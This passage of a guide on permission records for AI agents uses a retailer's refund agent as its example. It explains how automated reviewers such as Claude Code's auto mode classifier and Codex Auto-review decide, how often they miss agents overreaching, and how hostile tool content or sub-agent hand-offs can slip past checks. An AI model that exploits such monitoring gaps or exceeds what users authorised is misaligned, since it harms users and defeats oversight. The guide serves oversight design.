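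*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts, who judged whether a measurement was above or below 25% before seeing the AI's advice. Across 560 assessments, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because it's a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. But making their own estimates first may have protected the experts. For its largest refunds, the retailer could ask an employee to decide the amount before seeing the agent's proposal.

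The kind of participant matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online piecework platform, who had no stake in the task. Three others used experts doing a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four that found no bias used experts on suitable tasks. These results are a strong reason to doubt that the 13.6% applies to people checking their own work.

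The effort needed to disagree also affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the retailer's employees can approve a refund with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, they will probably approve too many refunds.

### How auto mode decides

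Many of Claude Code's actions in auto mode never reach the reviewing model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the agent can read and search files, edit files inside the project folder, and do anything the user's narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block actions.

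The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile text from outside. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A similar classifier at the retailer would receive the agent's request to refund £350, but not the price of £35 that the order system had just returned.

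The check has two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt, allows or flags each action. Flagged actions go to a slower stage, in which the model reasons before deciding whether to block them. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full process blocked 0.4%, or about 40 actions.

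The slower stage also approves some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The fast filter missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the shared copy of the code.

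When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a screen where it can ask, it stops.

Anthropic describes the 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

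Another way to improve a reviewer is to show it what an action does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a system called Caper, which runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the system. The reviewing model then reads a short report of the files and network connections the command touched, and Caper reverses any command the model blocks. In its developers' own tests on two benchmarks, Caper had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than six existing systems. The method suits commands whose effects stay inside the copy. It is harder to apply to an action such as a refund, because the retailer has no copy of the customer's bank to test it on.

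### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Auto-review covers only the requests that Codex would otherwise send to the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, these include commands that need more access than the sandbox gives, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website. Requests to operate another application on the user's computer still go to the user.

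The reviewing agent gets more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, but rarely does. With this design, the retailer's reviewer could compare the £350 refund with the £35 price. But the main agent's justification for the refund could also influence the reviewer's decision.

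Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. If a review times out, Codex sends the agent a message saying that the timeout doesn't show the action was unsafe. Users can overrule a denial. Their approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing agent can refuse again if the company's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

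Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. The first figure measures how often Auto-review agrees with users, who may have approved some requests without reading them. The second figure's relevance to real use depends on how closely the synthetic cases resemble real ones. Comparing the 90.3% with Anthropic's 83% doesn't show which reviewer is better, because the two companies used different cases. OpenAI says that Auto-review can still make mistakes and should complement other safeguards.

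### Choosing between a person and a model

The main argument for automated review is that it still works when there are many actions to review. A model doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, is available at any hour, and doesn't hold up long tasks. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

An employee can have the authority, which a model lacks, to make an exception to the rules, such as refunding a customer whose kettle broke the day after the returns period ended. She may also know things that aren't in the conversation, such as that the courier's depot flooded yesterday and many parcels really didn't arrive. She is answerable for her decision, so her manager can ask why she approved a refund and retrain her if the reason was poor. A model can generate a reason too, but it bears no consequences for being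 wrong, so responsibility stays with the people who chose to rely on it. Review by a second model also can't satisfy a law that requires meaningful human involvement.

If the employee approves refunds without reading them, the retailer has her name on the decision but gets no benefit from what she knows.

Human and model reviewers also fail differently. A model that misjudges one type of claim may misjudge every similar claim until somebody notices. Ten employees are less likely to all make the same mistake, but each will be less careful when tired or busy.

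Some engineers who use auto mode already decide what to review based on what is at stake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) interviews three of Anthropic's customers. The company presumably chose them because they like the product. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens," he says. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve any messages to other people.

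The same division would suit the retailer. A model can check the thousands of routine replies, while employees handle address changes, unusual refunds and cases that need an exception.

### The refund threshold with a weak reviewer

If the retailer's employees caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the break-even threshold would be 1.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.136), or about £551. No refund would be worth reviewing, because the payment system limits refunds to £500. The 800 monthly reviews that saved £720 under the earlier assumptions would lose about £874, because they would cost £1,200 and prevent only £326 of losses.

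The 13.6% comes from a very different task, in which Anthropic's testers were trying to get through a coding session when one dangerous command appeared. A refund clerk makes the same kind of decision all day with the order in front of her, and about one refund in 50 is wrong. Using the 59.6% from Yan's experiment instead would lower the threshold from £551 to about £126. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the clerk's catch rate, but the gap between the two thresholds shows how important it is to measure hers.

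The retailer can measure an employee's catch rate by adding test refunds with known answers to the queue, without telling her which ones they are. If she stops 30 of 50 wrong test refunds, her catch rate is about 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The test should also include some correct refunds, to show how often she stops those.

Large refunds are no safer when the threshold is higher. A £400 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong still costs the retailer £8 on average. The higher threshold only means that this reviewer isn't a cost-effective way to prevent the loss, so the retailer needs other safeguards. It could lower the limit on each refund, hold large payments for a day so it can cancel them, or wait to pay until the broken kettle is back at the warehouse.

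The retailer could also use an automated check. Suppose each check costs 1p and catches 89% of wrong refunds. The threshold is then 56p. If the check also wrongly stops 0.4% of genuine refunds, and each of those costs £10 in complaints and extra work, the threshold rises to about £2.76, which is still low enough to check almost every refund. But both error rates come from coding agents, so the retailer would have to test the check on refunds before relying on it.

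### Override rate and response time

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight and suggests two indicators. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean they are approving everything. Response time is how long reviewers take to decide, and a short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

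The approval software can record both indicators automatically, but the override rate can be badly misleading unless somebody also checks which decisions were right. If 2% of the 800 refunds that employees review each month are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject exactly those 16. A poor reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong refunds and wrongly stops 2% of the genuine ones would reject about 18, two of them wrong and 16 genuine. The poor reviewer would look slightly more vigilant than the perfect one because their override rate is higher.

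The rejection rate is more useful for spotting changes. If an employee normally rejects 3% of refunds and then rejects none for two weeks, a supervisor should look at what she approved. Response times need similar care, since an employee may need only 30 seconds to review a refund for a broken £100 kettle with a clear photograph. But if she spends four seconds on each refund for a whole afternoon and approves them all, she can't have opened the orders.

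### What to record about a reviewer

The record should state who or what the reviewer is, what information it receives, its measured errors, its workload and what happens when it can't decide. A reader can't judge what a review is worth from the label "human-reviewed" or "machine-reviewed" alone. The retailer's entries might look like this, with invented figures.

| | Refunds above the threshold | Replies to customers |
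|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Two employees on the refunds team, who can approve up to £500 | A named model and version, with instructions that the customer service manager maintains |
| Information it receives | The order, the conversation, photographs and past refunds | The draft reply, the customer's messages and the order |
| Measured errors | In September, stopped 30 of 50 wrong test refunds and 2 of 100 genuine ones | In September, missed 12 of 100 bad test replies and blocked 5 of 1,000 good ones |
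| Workload | 800 a month, about 19 per employee per working day | Every reply, day and night |
| Fallback | With no decision after one working day, the refund stays unpaid and the team leader gets an alert | After three blocks in a row, or if the model is unavailable, an employee takes over the conversation |

The entry on information should describe what the reviewer sees on the screen. IMDA recommends short, clear requests that show the risk, instead of long logs. CodeBuddy, for example, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands, such as a note that a backup command won't change the original database. Such explanations help people who can't read the command, but IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does. If the agent wrote the explanation, the record should include that fact, because the reviewer is then partly relying on the agent's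 account of its own action.

Each error figure needs a date and the number and kind of cases tested, since a result from coding is weak evidence about refunds. A new model version, a change to the reviewer's instructions or a heavier workload can make an old figure obsolete. For example, an employee who reviewed 19 refunds a day during the test may now review 90. If the retailer hasn't tested a reviewer, it should write "not measured" in that row, so that nobody mistakes the presence of a reviewer for evidence that the review works.

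## Writing the permission record

The retailer has now chosen a treatment for each action and tested its reviewers, so it can write the record. Each kind of action gets one entry, and every entry has the same nine fields.

### The fields of an entry

The first field of an entry describes the action and its effect, because a tool's name rarely shows what the tool does. "Process refund" could mean money leaves the retailer's account or a request only enters a queue. The second field lists the conditions and limits: amounts, currency, time periods and whose orders the entry covers.

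The third field is the treatment. The retailer should use its own five labels and not copy a label from its software. In Agno, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark an action as needing "required" or "audit" approval. A "required" action waits until a designated person signs off, while an "audit" action runs immediately and leaves a log entry. In the retailer's record, an "audit" action would be automatic with later review if somebody reads the log, and automatic if nobody does.

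The reviewer field names who can approve and up to what amount. Agno separates approval by the person who asked the agent to act from approval by someone with authority over the decision. In its example, a user who requests a $10,000 refund shouldn't also approve it. The approval software also has to identify the individual. A sample approval screen in Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sends "admin" as the approver's name, so a developer who copied it unchanged would get a log in which "admin" had approved everything.

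The record next describes what the reviewer sees, which limits what she can catch. Cloudflare recommends showing exactly what the action will do, including every value the agent has filled in, while IMDA wants requests kept short. A refund has only a few values, so the retailer can do both. This is harder with a 200-line script, and a reviewer who sees only a summary hasn't checked the script itself. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. Asking for one in both cases keeps rejection from taking more effort than approval.

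The sixth field records what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after four hours, alert a manager after 24 hours and stop waiting after seven days, when the developer can pass the request to someone else or reject it. The right times depend on the action. A week is tolerable for an expense claim, but approving a new delivery address is useless after the parcel has shipped.

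The entry then identifies what enforces the rule, such as an access key, the payment system or a sentence in the agent's instructions. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the agent is unable to exceed a limit or has only been asked to respect it. IMDA adds that limits written into instructions tend to vary between users.

The owner is the person who can change the entry and is accountable for it. In IMDA's description of a report-drafting agent at PwC Singapore, the owner of the use case is accountable for its responsible use, a technical team maintains the agent, and the people who use the drafts check them. The retailer should likewise not let its refund reviewers own the refund entries, because a reviewer could then raise the threshold to shorten her own queue.

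Last come the version and date. If the threshold changes in November, an auditor looking at an October refund needs the October rule.

### Three entries for the retailer

These entries use the limits from the earlier calculations, with invented owners and dates.

| Field | Read an order | Refund of £94 or less | Refund of more than £94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | Retrieves one order's items, prices, address and delivery status. Changes nothing, but brings personal data into the conversation | Sends money to the card that paid for the order. The retailer gets it back only if the customer returns it | Same as for smaller refunds |
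| Conditions and limits | Only orders on the account the customer has signed in to | No more than the price paid. Without review, at most £31 for a parcel reported missing, £150 a month per customer and £14,000 a day in total. Anything beyond these three limits follows the next column | No more than the price paid, and never more than £500. Also covers smaller refunds that exceed a limit in the previous column |
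| Treatment | Automatic | Automatic | Human-reviewed |
| Reviewer | None | None | Either of two employees on the refunds team, who stopped 30 of 50 wrong test refunds in September |
| What the reviewer sees | Not applicable | Not applicable | Amount, card, price paid, conversation, photographs and past refunds. The agent's reason appears last, labelled as the agent's |
| If nobody replies | Not applicable | Not applicable. If the payment system can't check the limits, it doesn't pay | After one working day the refund stays unpaid, the team leader gets an alert and the customer gets a message |
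| What enforces it | The order system, through a read-only key tied to the customer's sign-in | The payment system | The payment system, which holds the money until an employee approves from her own account |
| Owner | Customer service manager | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Version and date | ORDER-1, version 2, 1 September 2026 | REFUND-1, version 4, 1 October 2026 | REFUND-2, version 4, 1 October 2026 |

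"None" and "not applicable" are better than blank cells, because a blank could also mean that somebody forgot to fill in the field.

The two refund entries have to cover every amount without overlapping. "Under £94" and "over £94" would leave a refund of exactly £94 without a rule. The entries also have to show that a refund below £94 can still go to the queue. For example, a customer who has already had £120 back this month and asks for £35 will wait for an employee.

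The finance manager should keep the calculation behind the £94 threshold with the entry, so that anyone reading it in a year's time knows the figure depends on the share of wrong refunds that employees catch. The £94 is based on employees catching 80%, but the September test suggests about 60%, which would raise the threshold to £125. She could reasonably leave it at £94 until a larger test, since each review of a refund between £94 and £125 costs the retailer at most about 37p more than it saves.

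### Prose, settings files and HopSpec

The retailer could also write its refund rules as a sentence in a policy, such as "Small refunds are automatic, and larger ones need approval." Everyone can read this, but the payment system can't apply it, and two employees could disagree about whether £80 is small, whether three refunds of £80 count together, and who approves larger refunds.

A settings file removes much of that doubt. Many agent products use three kinds of rule: *allow* lets an action run, *ask* makes it wait for approval, and *deny* blocks it. In a simplified notation, the retailer's file might read:

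```
allow  read_order
allow  refund_original_card   amount <= 94
ask    refund_original_card   amount > 94
deny   refund_other_card
```

A program can apply these four lines the same way every time. But a real file would be much longer, and most customers and many managers couldn't read it. Exact rules can also be wrong. The second line allows a £90 refund to a customer who has already received £140 this month, because the file has no line for monthly totals. The fourth line blocks one tool by name, so it wouldn't cover a general tool that the payment company might add later and that can also pay other cards.

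Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a form between the two. In its High-Order Program framework, as IMDA describes it, a user states a goal in plain language, and AI software called an agent builder drafts a HopSpec, a document that sets out step by step what the agent should do and under which constraints. Compliance officers and other specialists can read and edit the HopSpec, and once the user confirms it, the builder turns it into code. In one case, a user asks whether any outgoing connections look like an intruder's. The builder proposes a procedure that checks file names, file locations and destination addresses, and the user revises it before the builder writes any code.

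This lets people who understand the rule check its wording, which a settings file rarely does. The weak point is the translation of the approved text into the code that the computer runs. The framework's built-in checks include reconstructing the original task from the output and comparing the response with other models' responses. These can catch a bad result, but they don't prove that the code matches every constraint in the text. IMDA gives no figures for how often the code and the text differ. If the retailer used such a system, it should at least test refunds of £93.99, £94.00 and £94.01 to see which ones wait for review.

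For most deployers, a table like the one above is the best starting point. A manager can read it, and its limits are precise enough for a programmer to turn into settings.

### What tool annotations leave out

The retailer didn't build all of its tools, so it depends partly on what their makers disclose. The four Model Context Protocol (MCP) hints mentioned earlier are called annotations, and each is either yes or no. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains them and the values software should assume when a hint is missing. The last column applies the hints to the retailer's refund tool.

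| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Assumed if missing | The refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Arguably no |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | No, since a second call could pay twice |
| Open-world | It deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Yes |

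The assumed values are cautious. Software that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that could destroy data and reach outsiders.

The client, the software that connects the agent to the tool, can use the hints to decide when to ask for approval. It might skip the question for read-only tools and show a warning for destructive ones. But nothing guarantees that the hints are true, and a dishonest maker can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. During the original design discussion, one of the protocol's creators asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The designers decided to call all such flags hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

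A hint given honestly can also mislead. The maker of a refund tool could fairly answer "no" to the destructive hint, because a refund only adds a payment. A client that asked for approval only before destructive actions would then pay refunds without asking. The hints also describe the tool rather than each call, so refunds of £5 and £500 carry the same four values. They don't show what the tool could do in combination with others.

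The retailer can use annotations from a supplier it trusts as a first draft of the "action and effect" field, then check them, but it shouldn't rely on them to enforce anything. Annotations also do little to inform users at present because, according to the March post, no MCP client shows them as context in its approval requests.

### What an agent card leaves out

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company. Suppose the retailer's agent needs to book a collection through the courier's agent. The courier's agent publishes an agent card, a file that other software can find at a standard web address. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the required fields, which include a name, description, version, connection details, capabilities and skills.

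Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference, defines "capabilities" as features of the connection, such as whether the agent can stream its responses, rather than tasks the agent can do. The skills are closer to what the retailer wants. Each has a name and a description, such as "book a collection", and the card can list the access that each skill requires. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat a skill's examples almost as product copy, because other agents read them when choosing where to send work. A card can also carry a digital signature, which verifies the domain it came from but not the accuracy of its contents.

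The standard card has no field for whether an action runs automatically or a person reviews it. The retailer can learn from the card that the courier's agent books collections, but not whether the agent charges the retailer's account without a person checking. Storyteq warns developers not to expect fields for tools or permissions in its agents' cards. The omission follows from the purpose of A2A, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes as letting agents work together without access to each other's internals. A company can then offer an agent without exposing how it works.

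Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent can also pause mid-task to request authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the standard deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If an employee approves one £12 collection, the two companies have to agree whether she has also approved a second. The retailer should ask the courier which bookings a person checks and enter the answer in its own record, dated and attributed to the courier.

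### When rules conflict

Several people may set rules for the same action. For example, a finance manager might let refunds of up to £94 go through automatically, and a shift supervisor might lower this to £60 for a week after a series of false claims. The record has to state which limit applies to a £75 refund. Products resolve such conflicts differently, and the two CodeBuddy pages described earlier give conflicting accounts.

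The strictest matching rule should generally apply, so that people lower down can tighten a limit but not loosen it. IMDA similarly suggests letting users set their own approval thresholds on top of the organisation's limits, and as a rule of thumb a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than she has herself. The supervisor's £60 would therefore apply, but if she had entered £150, the £94 limit would have stayed in force.

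It isn't always obvious which rule is strictest. In Anthropic's test, the model stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, although many people would rank human review as stricter than machine review. If one rule requires review by an employee and another requires review by a model, the safest reading is that the action needs both.

Permission modes make conflicts harder to see, because a mode can change how the software treats a rule without changing the rule's text. Many Claude Code users, for example, write a broad allow rule, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, to avoid constant questions. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but according to Anthropic it doesn't edit the user's settings file, and the rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

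The same settings file therefore produces different treatments.

| Action | Rule in the user's file | In manual mode | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a Python program | Broad allow rule | Automatic | Machine-reviewed |
| Run a code formatter | Narrow allow rule | Automatic | Automatic |
| Run another shell command | None | Human-reviewed | Machine-reviewed |
| Edit a file in the project folder | None | Human-reviewed | Automatic |

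Switching to auto mode adds a check to the first action, replaces a person with a model for the third, and removes the check before the fourth, so neither mode is simply stricter than the other. An auditor who had only the settings file would think that Python programs run unchecked, which is true in manual mode but not in auto mode.

According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that amount to almost the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

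The file and the mode together may not show every command that skips the review. Anthropic describes its list of rules to set aside as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete, so an unusual broad rule could still let commands through, and only a test would reveal this.

Organisations can add "hard deny" rules for actions the reviewing model should never approve, even if a user asks. But a user who wants to run such an action can leave auto mode or run the command herself. An administrator can set a default mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off, but a default may not stop users from switching. A company therefore shouldn't list an action as forbidden because of a hard deny rule unless something else also blocks it in the other modes.

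A record for such a product should state which actions the agent takes automatically and which a person reviews in each mode that users can select. It should also name who can change the mode. The retailer's record needs the same information if, for example, a "peak season" setting raises the automatic refund limit in December.

### Keeping one source

The £94 threshold could easily end up in five places: the record, the payment system, the agent's instructions, the refund team's handbook and a help page. If the finance manager changes it to £125 but misses one, the employees or the agent will follow the old limit.

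Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, had this problem with its source documents. IMDA reports that the agent was prone to wrong answers when its files held several versions of the same document, some of them expired. The company fixed this mainly by recording each document's version and expiry date, so the agent would use only current ones. The retailer's agent reads the refund policy before it pays, so an old policy left in its files could cause similar errors.

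The retailer should keep the limits in one structured file and have a program generate both the payment system's settings and the readable table from it. Each copy should show the version number. Some fields, such as the owner, will appear only in the table because the settings have no equivalent. Someone also has to check that the payment system loaded the new version.

A change to an agent's permissions may not take effect at once. Some systems fix the permissions when they issue the agent's access token, a temporary digital pass, so a lower limit has no effect until the agent gets a new token. AGNTCY's system checks its policy at every call, so a change can apply to the next call. If the retailer's tokens last an hour, the finance manager needs to know that the agent could keep paying under the old limit for up to an hour after she lowers it.

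### Reviewing changes and ending old approvals

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance or new legal requirements. For the retailer, these events would include a new version of the agent's model, a new function in the payment system and a drop in the employees' catch rate.

IMDA also suggests matching the review to the risk. A small change to the agent's instructions can have a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. This works for the refund threshold, which the payment system enforces regardless of the instructions, but works badly for a limit that exists only in the instructions. If only one sentence there keeps the agent from promising customers free delivery, even an edit that looks small changes the agent's permissions. The field that records what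 enforces each rule shows the retailer which edits need the fuller review.

Standing approvals need an end date because people add them much more readily than they remove them. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. IMDA recommends authority that expires at the end of a session or after a set time. At Terminal 3, each payroll authorisation covers only one monthly run. It sets a ceiling for that run and lists which employees' records the agent may use and which expense claims qualify.

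The retailer could do the same with its standing approval for replacement kettles under £40. The entry would identify the faulty batch, name the person who gave the approval and set an end date of 31 October. From 1 November, an employee would review replacements again unless someone had renewed the approval. If the approval had no end date, the agent might still be sending free replacements long after the last faulty kettle had left the warehouse.

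### Permissions passed to sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. The retailer's agent might pass refund claims to a sub-agent that specialises in payments, and the record has to cover what that sub-agent may do.

The main difficulty, which Anthropic found when designing auto mode, is that the main agent's instructions to a sub-agent can look as if they came from a person. They take the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would appear fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still available for comparison, and can block it. When the sub-agent returns its results, a second check looks for signs that hostile content misled it during the task. This check only adds a warning, and the sub-agent may already have acted by then.

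IMDA advises that authority should generally be non-transferable. The retailer's payments sub-agent should have its own entry and access key, and shouldn't inherit all of the main agent's permissions. The limits have to apply to all the agents combined. If the £150 monthly limit applied to each agent separately, a customer whose claims reached three sub-agents could collect £450 without review.

When a sub-agent needs approval, the request may pass back through several agents before it reaches a person. AGNTCY argues that this person needs to see both the original task and the exact action now proposed, since neither is enough to judge by on its own. For example, an employee who sees only "refund £140 to the original card" can't tell that the customer asked for a replacement, and if she sees only "resolve the complaint about the kettle", she doesn't know she is approving a payment.

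## What laws and official guidance require to be stated

The main European rules require organisations to tell certain people how an automated system works and whether a person is involved. None of them requires a permission record by that name, but the retailer can take most of these facts from its record. Some rules also set a standard for human involvement, and an action the retailer labels "human-reviewed" may not meet it.

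Suppose the retailer is based in the UK and also sells to customers in Ireland, so it has to follow both UK and EU law. These are the main duties to inform people.

| Rule | Who informs whom | What they have to tell them | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, which develops the system, informs the deployer | What the system can do, how people can oversee it and how its logs work | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
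| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer informs its workers and the people whom decisions affect | That it uses a high-risk system | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The provider informs anyone who deals with the system directly | That they are dealing with AI | Binding since August 2026 |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | The organisation responsible for the data informs the person | That it makes significant decisions automatically, with what logic and what consequences | Binding |
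| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation responsible for the data informs the person | Information about significant automated decisions, with a way to challenge them | Binding since February 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | The deployer informs users | What actions the agent can take, what data it can reach and what users are responsible for | Voluntary |

California and Canada have their own rules on automated decisions, so a deployer with users there has to check those separately.

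### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Annex III of the Act covers systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

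Many agents belong to neither group. The retailer's agent, which refunds kettles, is outside these fields, and so are most coding assistants. The classification depends on what a system is for, so a coding agent that could delete a live database may not be subject to these duties, while a simple program that ranks job applications is. Deployers who are unsure can consult the European Commission's guidelines on classification, which were still a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

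The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Older compliance guides still give the original date.

A provider whose system was on the market before those dates can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The amending law's explanation of this grace period doesn't define a significant change, so the rule is hard to apply to agents, whose providers may replace the underlying model several times a year. A provider that wants to rely on the grace period will need dated records of each version.

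### Instructions, oversight and logs

An employer that buys a recruitment agent is its deployer, and the company that developed it is the provider. An employer that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official online text of that part of the Act, sets out the provider's main duty to inform the deployer. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable misuse that could cause harm, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The article doesn't require a list of automatic and reviewed actions. But the information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and a provider could hardly describe how people oversee an agent without explaining when it stops for their review.

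The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance. For some systems, it may be enough for a trained person to watch the agent and be able to stop it. An employer therefore can't tell which actions a person reviews from a supplier's statement that its agent "complies with Article 14". The article requires specific approvals only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police, migration, border and asylum work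 where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this requirement is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can show a recruiter a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but her employer decides whether she has ten applications to review that morning or 300.

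The employer has duties of its own under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It has to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period;
- tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system at the workplace;
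- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The last duty applies however carefully a person reviews the output, so an employer must still tell job applicants about the agent even if a recruiter approves its choices. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, and can't use one they find is missing from the EU's database.

The EU AI Act's logging rule is weaker than an auditor might expect. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu with the postponed dates, requires high-risk systems to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. An AI recruitment agent's log might therefore show that somebody approved a shortlist at 10:42 but not who approved it.

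*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging only inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't meet Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was supposed to do what, or to oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs don't reveal. This is an academic argument, and a regulator might accept a less detailed log. But an employer that claims a person made the decision will need evidence of it under data protection law, so it has good reason to log the reviewer's name and what they opened.

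### Duties for ordinary agents

Some parts of the AI Act apply to the retailer even though its agent isn't high-risk. According to the European Commission, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one directly. The retailer can meet this duty with a clear notice in the chat window telling customers they are talking to an AI system. The notice doesn't have to say that the system can refuse a refund without human review.

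One duty in Article 50 depends on human review. Deployers must disclose that AI generated a text published on a matter of public interest, unless a person reviewed it or took editorial control. If the retailer's agent wrote and published a warning about kettles that catch fire, the retailer might have to label it as AI-generated unless an employee had reviewed it first.

The 2026 amendments also changed the Act's rule on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the staff's training and how they use the system. They don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The rule gives the retailer a reason to train the employees who review refunds, but it doesn't set a standard for how well they have to perform.

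Article 13 doesn't cover the retailer's agent, so the retailer has to use its contracts to get instructions from its suppliers. IMDA recommends that deployers settle each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection, and ask outside suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. If a supplier won't provide this information, the deployer can narrow what it uses the agent for or keep sensitive data away from it.

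### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's examples are an automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without any human intervention. The right applies whether or not the AI system is high-risk.

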